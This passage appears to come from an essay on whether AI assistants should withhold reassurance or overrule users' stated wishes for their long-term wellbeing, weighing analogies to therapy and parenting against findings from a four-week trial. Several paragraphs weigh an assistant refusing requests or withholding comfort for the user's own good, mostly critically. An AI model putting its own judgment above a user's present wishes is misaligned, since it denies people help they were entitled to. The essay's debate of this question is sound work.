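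The reply about imposing values is less convincing because, as with treatment preferences, people may not want on the day what they chose in advance. The panic client might choose the coach at home, then overrule it at the bus stop and ask for a taxi. If the coach gives in at once, her earlier choice has little effect. If it refuses, it puts her earlier wish above her present one. As a compromise, the coach could reasonably remind her once of what she wanted, ask if she still wants it, and help her get the taxi if she does not.

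Anderson and colleagues weaken their case by comparing a good assistant to a parent who refuses a child's requests for sweets. Parents have authority over their children, but users have not given a technology company that kind of authority. The comparison with a therapist works better, because a client can argue with her therapist or leave.

Making the mode optional does not solve the problem either. People who most want reassurance may be the least likely to choose a coach, even if they would benefit from one. Users' choices also depend partly on the assistants they have already used, since people in the four-week trial became more interested in AI companionship after using a warmer version. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can steer users, and want both to be checked independently.

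Someone must also decide what wellbeing means. A man who gives up his evenings to care for his father may score low on life satisfaction and still think he is living as he should. An assistant trained to raise his score might encourage him to do less, which could harm his father. Anderson and colleagues would therefore also limit harm to people outside the conversation. An assistant that helps a user reach a goal she has stated is easier to defend than one that chooses the goal for her.

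### Where the comparison with therapy fails

Most people do not use an AI assistant as a therapist. Before the four-week trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Someone who asks for a bus timetable can soon tell whether it was right, so her immediate rating may come close to measuring the outcome.

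A therapy client has also agreed to a plan, including its unpleasant parts, whereas a user who asks an assistant for comfort has not, so she may reasonably find the assistant unhelpful if it withholds comfort for her own good.

The therapist also knows that the man who worries about his stove has OCD, so she can refuse to reassure him. An assistant that hears the same worry from a stranger doesn't know whether he is asking for the fifth time or has really left the gas on. The therapist can find out next week how her patient is doing and change the plan, but the assistant may never hear from the stranger again.

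Exposure therapy also has trials showing that its discomfort is worth bearing, but developers can't assume the same of discomfort caused by an assistant. The colder versions in the four-week trial did no more for people's wellbeing than the warmer ones, so making assistants less friendly would not by itself make them more therapeutic.

Developers can randomly assign large numbers of consenting users to two versions of a model and compare how they are doing months later, which a therapist has too few clients to do. But a therapist who misjudges what helps affects only her own clients, while a developer can repeat the mistake with everyone who uses the model.

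The comparison with therapy works best for chatbots that people use as treatment, and for general assistants when someone keeps returning with the same fear. Those repeated returns give the assistant a reason to ask whether its answers are helping.
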